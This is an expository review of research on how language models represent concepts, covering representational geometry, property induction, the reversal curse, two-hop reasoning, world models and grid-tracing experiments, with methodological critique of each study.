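No single property explains good performance in every case. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found that differences in accuracy between human visual areas came from the distance between centres, whereas differences between the layers of artificial networks came mostly from dimension. In *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) applied the theory to LLaMA-3-8B and found patterns across its layers that are specific to language models.

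In these tests, the training and test examples come from the same cloud, so the tests don't measure transfer to a new condition. If every land animal in the examples were a bird, the formula would describe the cloud of land birds and could be badly wrong about mice.

### Classification inside a prompt

In these experiments, an outside learner classifies the examples. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, asked whether geometry also affects how well a language model itself classifies examples in its prompt. They tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights on sentences about everyday moral questions.

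To prevent the models from relying on familiar categories, the researchers took the labels from each model's own hidden states. They chose a direction in the hidden-state space at one layer and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 according to which side of the centre its hidden state lay on along that direction. Some directions accounted for much of the variation among sentences, and others for very little. The prompt contained up to 500 sentences, each followed by its label, and the model had to predict each label from the sentences and labels before it.

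Models learned labels based on high-variance directions much better than those based on low-variance ones. Variance therefore indicated which distinctions a model could learn from examples, although Lampinen and colleagues had shown that a feature's variance is a poor guide to whether a network computes it. Because each label was defined by a linear rule, a linear probe trained at the chosen layer could in principle recover all of them. Whether a probe could recover a label at that layer was thus no guide to whether the model could learn it.

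As successful learning progressed, the two classes moved apart in the final layer and each became more compact. Xiong and colleagues correlated accuracy with several measures of this geometry:

| Measure | Eight models, moral sentences | Qwen3 4B, five sets of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (how easily a plane separates the classes) | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Radius (spread within a class) | −0.78 | −0.55 |
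| Dimension | −0.87 | −0.58 |

Xiong and colleagues' negative result for dimension may not contradict Sorscher and colleagues, who found more dimensions to be an advantage, because the studies measure dimension differently. Xiong and colleagues use a measure from the theory of how easily a plane can separate whole clouds of points, where extra dimensions make separation harder. In Sorscher and colleagues' few-example theory, extra dimensions reduce the noise from having few examples. So it isn't safe to assume that lower dimension is better in general.

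The correlations also don't show that better geometry causes better answers. The final layer is right before the output, so the classes may separate there because the model has already computed the labels. Both accuracy and separation tend to rise as the prompt gets longer, which alone would produce a correlation.

Xiong and colleagues then compared the models' answers with those of six simple learners applied to the same final-layer states. The nearest-average rule matched the models' answers best. But some linear learners more flexible than that rule got more of the labels right than the models did, so the final layer held information about the correct answers that the models did not fully use.

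## Inference tests: does a fact about one concept carry over to related ones?

In an inference test, researchers give a model a fact about one concept, either in the prompt or through further training, and check which conclusions it draws about related concepts. Unlike similarity comparisons and probes, which examine a model's hidden states, an inference test examines its answers, so it works even for closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't see. A good test also includes conclusions that should *not* follow, because otherwise a model that extended every fact to everything would get a perfect score.

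### Invented properties

Someone who learns that dogs have a certain hormone will probably conclude that corgis have it too. Psychologists call this *property induction*, and they disagree about how people do it. Some think people store a taxonomy in which corgis are a kind of dog, while others think people just judge how similar the two categories are. Sloman found in 1998 that people extended new properties of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. This favours the similarity explanation, since people who relied only on a taxonomy would treat all birds alike.

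Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked which explanation fits language models. They used made-up properties so that a model couldn't have learned the answers in training. Typically, they told a model that dogs are "daxable" and asked it to answer yes or no to whether corgis are daxable.

The categories came from THINGS, the database of everyday objects that Xu and colleagues used. Rodriguez and colleagues took 2,016 pairs of a broad category and one of its members. They added an equal number of non-members for each broad category, half of them very similar to it and half very dissimilar, for a total of 4,032 questions.

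Similarity was measured in two ways, using word-sense vectors learned from text and SPoSE, a set of vectors fitted to people's choices in an odd-one-out task. In SPoSE, the cosine with "bird" is 0.92 for a bee and 0.82 for a penguin. If a model is told that birds are "daxable", a made-up property, it would therefore extend the property to bees before penguins if it relied only on similarity, and to penguins before bees if it relied on taxonomy.

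For each question, the researchers computed

relative probability of yes = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" a probability of 0.15, its score is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. An answer counted as correct if the score was above 0.5 for a member or below 0.5 for a non-member. In a separate check, the two halves of the question mentioned different invented properties, so the right answer was always "no". Each cell below gives the result for the questions based on word senses, then for those based on SPoSE.

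| Model | Correct on members and non-members | Correct when the properties differ | Rank correlation of "yes" with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84, 0.79 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.26, 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.42, 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86, 0.79 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.37, 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.34, 0.65 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 in the first two columns, so all four models were clearly sensitive to taxonomy. The correlations in the last column are harder to interpret. Members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members, so even a model that used only taxonomy would show some correlation with similarity.

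A better test is to compare similar and dissimilar cases separately among members and non-members. The average relative probability of "yes" was largely above 0.5 for members, whether similar or not, and rarely above 0.5 for non-members. In both groups, it was higher for similar cases. So taxonomy mostly determined the answer, and similarity shifted its probability.

This graded pattern isn't necessarily a fault. "Birds are daxable" could be a generalization with exceptions, like "birds fly", in which case it is reasonable to be less sure about penguins. Sloman didn't test people on non-members such as bats, so we can't tell from his results whether people would show the whole pattern.

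### Taxonomy and similarity inside the model

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the hidden state that these answers depended on. They hypothesised that a model computes an internal yes-or-no value for "B is a kind of A" and combines it with the statement that A has the property. If so, changing only that value should change the answer.

The study looked for the "kind of" value with a method called *distributed alignment search*. The method learns a rotation of the hidden-state space at one layer and token to pick out a subspace, which need not line up with the original coordinates. Suppose the answer to a question about birds and orchids is no, and the answer to one about birds and robins is yes. The method copies the contents of the subspace from the robin question into the orchid question. If the subspace holds the "kind of" value and little else, the model should now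 answer yes about orchids. The score is the share of new question pairs on which the model answers as the hypothesis predicts.

The score at the best location in each model was between 0.80 and 0.90. The effect was strongest near the last token of the second category's name, at about layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma. Copying at the first category's name had little effect. As with probes, the training itself might account for the result, so the researchers also trained the method to produce two irrelevant words, "chart" and "view", instead of yes and no. This version always scored lower.

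However, the subspace did not isolate taxonomy. On the hardest cases, which were dissimilar members and similar non-members, the best scores with SPoSE similarity fell from 0.80–0.85 to 0.63–0.67. With word-sense similarity, they fell only from 0.86–0.90 to 0.81–0.85. When the researchers trained the method only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, which taxonomy and similarity explain equally well, the subspace it found relied more on similarity.

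Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are fundamentally entangled in these models, but that may be too strong. The models' own answers were probably least reliable on the hardest cases, which would lower the score even if the subspace held only taxonomy. A different search might also find a cleaner subspace. Still, the results show that a model can answer most taxonomic questions correctly without a clean internal taxonomy.

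### Does background knowledge predict answers?

An earlier approach used facts that models might already have learned. *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model's knowledge about a concept predicts its success on other questions about that concept. If a model has learned that trees grow on mountains and that tundra has no trees, we might expect it to do better on a question about tree lines.

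They started with multiple-choice questions about common sense. For each one, they looked up how its concepts were related in ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, and turned each relation into a yes-or-no question, such as whether people use books for school. They paired every true fact with a false one. The background score was

½ × (share of true facts accepted + share of false facts rejected)

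Answering yes to every question scores only 0.5 on this measure, which mattered because some of the smaller models had a strong bias towards yes.

*Conceptual consistency* measures how well the background score predicts which main questions the model gets right. The researchers ranked the questions by background score and computed the *average precision*. For example, suppose the model got the first, second and fourth of four ranked questions right. The share of right answers up to and including each of those questions is 1, 1 and 0.75, so the average precision is about 0.92.

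Sahu and colleagues tested models with up to 66 billion parameters. Consistency was fairly low. It generally rose with size, but the two largest models had the same score. Accuracy on the main questions improved more with size than background knowledge did.

The rise in consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because average precision depends on how many questions the model gets right. If the background scores were random, average precision would be about 0.3 for a model with 30% accuracy and about 0.6 for one with 60%. Larger models could therefore look more consistent just because they are more accurate. Subtracting each model's accuracy would give a fairer comparison.

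### Correct definitions and wrong applications

We usually assume that someone who can define a haiku can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is reasonable for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. A few questions can therefore rule out all the likely misunderstandings, and the paper calls a minimal set that does so a *keystone*. A model that passes the keystone but still misapplies the concept has *Potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

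The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

- When deciding whether something was an example of the concept, the models had an average "Potemkin rate" of 0.55. The paper doubles the error rate for this task so that 1 corresponds to guessing, which means that about 27% of the answers were wrong.
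- When producing an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40% of the time.
- When editing something so that it became, or stopped being, an example, they also failed 40% of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it answered that the words didn't rhyme.

The study's main weakness is that it didn't give people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues list mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but this doesn't show how often people would fail overall. Some tasks were hard to judge, such as deciding whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias. People can also recite definitions that they can't apply. The researchers accept this for the quadratic formula, so they also tried requiring several correct applications as part of the keystone,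 which made later success only modestly more likely.

A second test needed no human graders. The researchers took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write related questions and answer them. They then asked the same model, in a separate query, to grade the answers. They treat any disagreement as a misunderstanding by either the answerer or the grader, and so regard the resulting average rate of 0.62 as a lower bound. However, some disagreements could be slips. In the paper's example, a model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected the answer when grading it, a mistake that many people who know what a third cousin is would also make.

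The paper's measures also rank models differently. One measure, incoherence, is how often a model fails to recognise its own examples of a concept, again scaled so that 1 corresponds to guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on incoherence and 0.46 on the self-grading test, while o3-mini scored 0.03 and 0.66. If both tests measured how well a model understands concepts, we would expect their rankings to agree more.

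Recent work hasn't settled how models compare with people. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) had models repeatedly revise their definitions of 20 concepts in response to counterexamples, and notes that a proper comparison would require people to do the same task. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, Mancoridis and colleagues are right that a test designed for people may not be valid for models, even if the rates they report are too high. Those rates also come from models that are now well out of date.

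### Facts learned in one direction

Researchers can control what a model has learned by training it on new facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, with the name first for some facts and the description first for others. They then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

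| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers asked for the name that matched a description, the right name was no more probable than a random one, so they found no sign of partial learning behind the wrong answers. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help. There was a similar gap with real facts: GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

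In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), models given standard next-token training still scored close to 0% on reversals. Masked training, which hides parts of a sentence and has the model fill them in, raised accuracy on invented celebrities to 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B. For Gemma, the masked training was adapted to next-token prediction.

This improvement doesn't mean the models learned to reverse facts. Masked training sometimes hides the first name in a sentence, so the model is trained to predict that name from the rest of the sentence, which is almost exactly the task in the reverse question. When the researchers never hid the first name, accuracy fell to 0%.

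The hidden states also suggested that the models stored the two directions separately. A fact and its reverse were far apart, with no sign of a common step from one to the other. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between two unrelated facts. In BERT, it mostly couldn't distinguish that step from the step between two facts about the same person. A non-linear connection is still possible, but the result shows how a model can pass an inference test without linking the two things the test is about.

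*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) concludes that models can understand inverse relations but fail at reversals because they learn to predict text from left to right. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept next-token prediction but changed the training data. A model with a billion parameters then got 50% of reversals right, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone.

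### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Some questions require two facts. To say where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to work out that Russ is married to Hay and then recall where Hay was born. Researchers call these *two-hop* questions. If the model must answer immediately, it has to make the connection in its hidden states.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 sets of a person, a spouse and a city of birth. They trained several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn how to combine facts. They used the other 243 sets for testing.

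The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They did well when they could write out their reasoning, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two models that allowed a finer measurement assigned the right answer no higher probability than an answer taken from another question.

The results were better when one of the facts came from the model's original training. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. It recalled the new facts over 99% of the time and the old ones about 65%. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, its accuracy should have been roughly 64%, but it was about 20%. This is good evidence that models can combine facts internally, though not reliably.

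Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in the middle step. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns who Russ married, but to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The hidden state that produces a name may not work for looking up facts about that person. This would explain why writing the name down helps, but not why having one older fact helps, which the researchers leave open.

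The more recent *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models may fail to combine facts even when all of them are in the prompt. It gave models the birth years of three people and told them that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. It then asked for a birth year that models could work out only by using both kinds of fact. None of the models reliably beat guessing, including those with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B did better than chance on a similar task in Balesni and colleagues' study, but it had also been trained further to follow instructions. Models in use today are much larger, so these results mostly show that the ability develops late.

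Training can also target the ability directly. On two-hop questions, models using the method in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) were nearly as accurate as with written reasoning, and clearly more accurate than with other methods that don't write out the steps.

### What follows from an edit

Researchers can also change a single fact in a model's weights and see what else changes. These further changes are called *ripple effects*. A good edit changes the facts that depend on the edited one and leaves the rest alone. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, but should still place the Louvre in Paris.

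Edits often fail to carry over to related facts, possibly because models store those facts separately. For example, a model might have learned directly from text that the Eiffel Tower is in France, rather than inferring it from the tower being in Paris. Changing the stored city would then leave the stored country unchanged.

It isn't always clear how far an edit should spread. Rodriguez and colleagues note that earlier studies of edits to categories assumed that every member would inherit a category's properties. But their results show that models extend properties less readily to dissimilar members even without an edit. If we edited a model to treat whales as fish, a weak effect on its other answers about whales could come from a flaw in the edit or from this normal tendency. Comparing the edited category with an unedited one of similar typicality would help separate the two.

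### Why a fact in the prompt is often more useful

Berglund and colleagues noticed that models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in the prompt or through further training. The model got nearly all the reversals about the invented celebrities right when the facts were in the prompt, and almost none after training.

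The difference makes sense given how these models work. When a fact is in the prompt, the model has hidden states for both the composer's name and the title. If the question mentions *Abyssal Melodies*, attention can find the earlier mention of the title and pick up the composer's name from nearby, whichever came first. Training on the same sentence only adjusts the weights so that the composer's name leads to the title, and nothing in that process requires the reverse. Attention can also combine two separate facts in the prompt, while a model that relies on its weights has to retrieve one before it can look up the other.

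The advantage was smaller with more complicated material. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories based on real animals and objects, but replaced the real words with invented ones. They might state that "gruds" are a type of "abmes" and that abmes are "rony", then test whether the model inferred that gruds are rony. Including the text in the prompt still helped with reversals and with inferences like this one. Training alone also produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the hierarchy pointed to the same answers.

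The hardest questions were about categories for which the model had only one fact, the larger category they belonged to. Putting the text in the prompt hardly helped. Models did well on a similar task in Rodriguez and colleagues' study, but those models already knew that corgis were dogs and had to use only one new statement. Here they had to find the relevant facts in a large collection of documents about unfamiliar things.

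The researchers could get some of the prompt's advantage through training. They put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write down what followed from them, and then trained on those conclusions as well as the documents. This often worked better than using the prompt alone. However, some of those conclusions were probably also in the test, so the trained model may have been recalling them rather than inferring them.

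### Rules that nobody stated

Training sometimes works better than a prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". The examples did not include this city's name, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from it. One of the unnamed places was Paris. When asked to name the places, the model gave the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also answer questions about the local food.

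The model could also infer other hidden facts. After training on individual inputs and outputs of a function such as x + 14, it could often write down the function. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, even though it had trained only on the other direction. Treutlein and colleagues think the model avoided the reversal curse here because the functions were simple and it already knew how to invert them.

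Performance was uneven, and the model struggled with more complex functions. It also did poorly when each example came from one of two functions, with no label to show which. To check that the model wasn't just guessing common answers, the researchers also measured how often it gave each correct answer when asked about a different function or place. It gave the answer more often when asked about the function or place it was correct for.

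GPT-3.5 did worse when it had up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and couldn't write out its reasoning. This is consistent with the results on reversals, because a reversal needs just one fact that is stated in full, which attention can find. To work out a city's location, the model has to find a pattern across many examples, none of which states the answer, and training can adjust the weights a little for each one.

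Treutlein and colleagues contrast their results with research on editing, where new facts generally don't spread to related questions. An edit usually changes one statement, while a model could predict their training data well only by learning something equivalent to the city's location. In a later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models used facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples they saw later. The paper also cites research in which models could describe the behaviour they had learned from examples.

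### How these tests can mislead

A correct conclusion isn't evidence of inference if the model had already learned it. Researchers can prevent this by using invented names and properties, and can confirm that it worked by checking that the model scores no better than chance before it learns the facts. But invented facts can make a model look less capable than it is. If Balesni and colleagues had stopped after their first experiment, they might have concluded that models couldn't combine separately learned facts at all.

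With real facts, a model can also get the right answer through word association. A common example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer the United States because her name often appears near it. To avoid this, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues instead used multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option was true of something else in the hierarchy, so the model couldn't succeed just by recognising familiar combinations of words.

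The format of a question can cause failures that have nothing to do with inference. Sahu and colleagues asked each background question in several ways and took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Including questions in the same format that need no inference also helps, because if a model fails those too, the format may be the problem. With their celebrity questions, Berglund and colleagues worried instead that GPT-4 might have learned to avoid answering questions about private individuals. They also tested Llama models without that kind of training and found the same gap between parents and children.

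When a model reasons in writing, it can answer correctly even if its representations don't connect the relevant facts. Once it writes that Russ is married to Hay, that fact is in its context, and finding Hay's birthplace takes only one more step. This is fine if the goal is only a correct answer. But to test whether the model's representations connect the two facts, researchers have to ask for an immediate answer and compare it with the answer the model gives after reasoning. Even a correct immediate answer doesn't show whether the model combined the two facts or used a shortcut. Researchers who traced two-hop answers inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found both two-step reasoning and shortcuts.

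## Artificial worlds where the right structure is known

When a test uses real facts, researchers seldom know exactly what the model learned in training, and they may disagree about which conclusions should follow. An artificial world, such as a board game, a grid of words or a simulated solar system, avoids both problems. Its designer knows how everything in it is connected, so they can compare the distances between hidden states with the true distances and mark every answer about a new case as right or wrong. But success or failure on a grid of words may be weak evidence of how a model handles real subjects such as animals or history.

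### What counts as a world model

Researchers often describe these experiments as a search for a *world model*, a term that people use in many ways. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition that experiments can test. Take the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The world is the position on the board, and the network's input is the list of moves so far. The network's hidden states contain a world model if a simple function g recovers a simplified description of the world from them:

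g(hidden state) = φ(world)

Here φ turns the world into the description, such as what is on each of the 64 squares, and g is usually a linear probe. Many uninteresting cases would satisfy this equation, so Li and colleagues add further conditions:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could recover the description directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could recover the description from the output. Otherwise the task itself would force the network to represent it.
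- It is *causal* if the description determines at least some aspect of the output.

Li and colleagues aren't sure that the maps Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2 meet the requirement that a world model be learned, because counts of which words occur together already reflect geography.

Othello provided the best-known example. In 2022 a group that included all three of these researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still recover the contents of each square from its hidden states, and changing those states to match a different position changed the moves it predicted. The original probes had to be non-linear because they classified discs as black or white. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked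 too if they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Closer study also found that the network relies on many brittle rules of thumb. Li and colleagues accept this finding, and treat an approximate match as evidence that a network has a world model, though one that explains only part of what the network does.

### A grid that exists only in the prompt

Othello-GPT learned its world from many games. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*), a different group from the Park and colleagues who studied taxonomies, asked whether a language model could learn a new structure from a single prompt. They invented the graph-tracing task that Lepori and colleagues later used for their word grids. Park and Lee's main grid had 16 words arranged four by four, and each step of the random walk went to a horizontal or vertical neighbour.

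Park and colleagues averaged each word's recent hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. When the walk was long enough, the plot looked like the grid. They also arranged words in a ring. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as they were in the ring. The ordinary meanings persisted more strongly when the words were the days of the week in a shuffled order. The two main directions still showed the days in their usual order, and the new order appeared only in the next two. The model nevertheless learned to follow the new order.

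Two measures show how well hidden states match the true layout. *Dirichlet energy* adds up the squared distances between words that are neighbours in the layout:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring pairs i and j

A low value means that neighbours have similar hidden states. The raw value would also be zero if every word had the same hidden state, so researchers usually divide it by the same sum over all pairs. *Distance correlation* is the correlation, across pairs of words, between the distance between their hidden states and the number of steps between them in the layout. It works like RSA, except that one of the two tables contains the true distances.

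Suppose four words lie on a line in the order apple, sand, math, car, and that each hidden state is a single number.

| Hidden states | apple | sand | math | car | Energy divided by total | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Two clumps | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| In order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

In the scrambled row, the squared distances between neighbours are 9, 4 and 1, for a sum of 14. The total over all six pairs is 20, so the ratio is 14/20 = 0.70. Random orderings average 0.50, because three of the six pairs are neighbours. The energy of the two clumps is not far above that of the correct order, although nothing distinguishes "apple" from "sand". Distance correlation separates these two cases more clearly.

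In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing valid next words. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it. They also considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies words it has seen next to the current one. If a grid has n words and the model has seen l of them, drawn at random, the chance that a particular word has already appeared is

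1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For 25 words and a sequence of 50, this is 87%. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, so it did not follow this curve. But the calculation assumes that one sighting is enough for perfect recall, or two in a second version. A less reliable copying mechanism could have produced a different curve.

### Is the grid a cause or a by-product?

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying explains most of these results. The copying relies on two kinds of attention head, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. *Previous-token heads* add information about the preceding word to each hidden state. *Induction heads* then find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve whatever followed them. If "bird" once followed "apple", these heads make "bird" more likely after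 the next "apple". The model can do this without a map because every two consecutive words in the walk are neighbours, so the copied word is always a valid step.

Llama-3.1-8B normally gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 0.40, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30. Disabling 32 other heads reduced it only to about 0.85. The grid pattern was still present when the induction heads were disabled, but it broke up when the previous-token heads were disabled.

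That last result suggests that the grid comes from previous-token heads mixing each word's hidden state with that of a neighbour. Averaging over many visits mixes it with all its neighbours. If words start with unrelated vectors of equal length and we add to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid end up with a cosine of about 0.4, two diagonal ones about 0.1, and words more than two steps apart about 0. When Arditi did this with random vectors, a clear grid appeared in the plot after one round of mixing.

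Arditi acknowledges that this account is incomplete. Previous-token heads are active from the beginning of the prompt, but the grid becomes visible only later. The grid also seems to have some effect on the output. Park and colleagues altered the last word's hidden state along the two main directions to move it to another position on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 57% of the time, compared with 17% when they changed nothing. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a newsletter post by jackransome, describes removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained the grid. This lowered accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. When the 32 strongest copying heads were already disabled, removing the grid lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%, which is close to chance. However, much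 of the grid's contribution to the predictions may be part of the copying process.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, used a harder version of the task that rules out the simplest form of copying. They gave each position on the grid four related words, such as four animals, and showed the model one of them at random on each visit. They left some pairs of words from neighbouring positions out of the prompt. Gemma 2 27B still scored the words that would complete these pairs above words from non-neighbouring positions, though by less than for pairs it had seen. It must have generalised somehow, but it may not have needed a map of the grid. If it saw a food word follow an animal word, it could have expected food after other animals too, using categories it already knew.

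Hosseini and colleagues also measured how straight a path the hidden states follow from one word to the next. On the grids, the path became straighter as predictions improved. When the prompt contained separate questions and answers, the path through the answers did not consistently straighten, even when the model answered correctly. This geometric sign of learning may therefore appear in some kinds of prompt but not others.

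### Applying a rule to the grid

To test whether a model can use a map, we need questions it can't answer by copying. Lepori and colleagues' rule task includes such questions, for example which word lies two cells below "city". Whether a representation is inert depends on the task. A grid might help a model continue a walk but be inert when the model has to apply a rule.

The open models were three sizes of Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The researchers used four-by-four and five-by-five grids, as well as lines of 16 and 25 words. For each model and layout, they chose the walk length that gave the highest average distance correlation, so that the models would have a good map to work with. The prompt usually included ten examples of the rule.

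The accuracy of about 40% on the four-by-four grid is less impressive than it sounds. For the rule "one cell down", a model could simply name any word it had seen next to the one in the question. Twelve words have another word below them. Two of these have two neighbours, six have three and four have four, so guessing a neighbour at random would be right

(2 × ½ + 6 × ⅓ + 4 × ¼)/12 = ⅓

of the time. On a line, the same strategy gets slightly over half the answers right.

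Naming a neighbour doesn't work for "two cells down", but a model could still guess by elimination. Only eight words on a four-by-four grid have a word two cells below them, and the prompt used six of these as examples. The examples and their answers take up 12 of the 16 words, and the question takes up one more. A model that ruled out all 13 would have three words left and would guess correctly a third of the time. Lepori and colleagues give no baseline for this strategy, so it is hard to tell how much of the 40% came from using the grid.

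Results were much better with written coordinates, so poor rule-learning wasn't the main cause of the problem. Walks of about 1,500 words didn't help. Lepori and colleagues also compared the hidden states for words in the walk with those for the same words in the rule examples. Relative Dirichlet energy was higher in the examples, which means that the hidden states matched the grid less closely where the model had to use it. This evidence is indirect because they didn't alter the grid to see whether the answers changed, but it makes their conclusion plausible.

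They gave the same rules to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could reason in writing before answering. Some models did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates in words, so the rule wasn't the difficulty. When asked to describe the layout behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the rule mapped one position to another, improved their accuracy but didn't make it perfect. Restricting written reasoning mostly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, but it sometimes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's a great deal.

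These models are from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the best models may no longer fail on grids.

### Demonstrations that bring the grid into use

In a direct reply that appeared in September 2026, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues put complete demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration contained a walk over a grid, examples of the rule "two cells to the right" and the correct answers, with the words in a new arrangement each time. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. In the three Qwen3 models studied most closely, it improved on all five layouts tested and levelled off as the number of demonstrations approached 32. Demonstrations on a layout with a different shape also helped.

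Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used at most three demonstrations and kept every word in the same position throughout.

Demonstrations did not improve the grid. They hardly changed relative Dirichlet energy for the final walk, and a linear probe could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with or without them. However, they moved the grid to a different part of the space, and a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. The words in the final question's rule examples also lined up better with the grid, partly reversing the fading that Lepori and colleagues had found.

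To test whether the models used the grid, Matsutani and colleagues erased it from the hidden states and compared the damage with the effect of erasing an unrelated subspace of the same size. Relative to this control, erasing the grid did more damage when the prompt included demonstrations. The researchers conclude that the models used the grid more with demonstrations, though still only partly, and that shortcuts such as ruling out words account for some of the improvement. The result still changes how we should read the earlier failures, because a representation that is unused in one prompt may become useful in another without becoming more accurate.

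### Does predicting orbits teach a model about gravity?

Graph tracing tests what a model can do with a structure from its prompt. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked instead at structure that a network might have learned in training. They reasoned that a network that has learned how a world works should rely on that knowledge when it learns a new task from a few examples. Their *inductive bias probe* tests for this. Unlike the probes discussed earlier, it doesn't read hidden states. It works as follows:

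1. Train a network to predict sequences from a known world, such as lists of Othello moves.
2. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of that world. For Othello, each board position gets a random label of 0 or 1.
3. Train the network further on each dataset separately, and record its predictions for new inputs.
4. Check whether inputs that lead to the same state get the same prediction, and whether inputs that lead to different states tend to get different ones.

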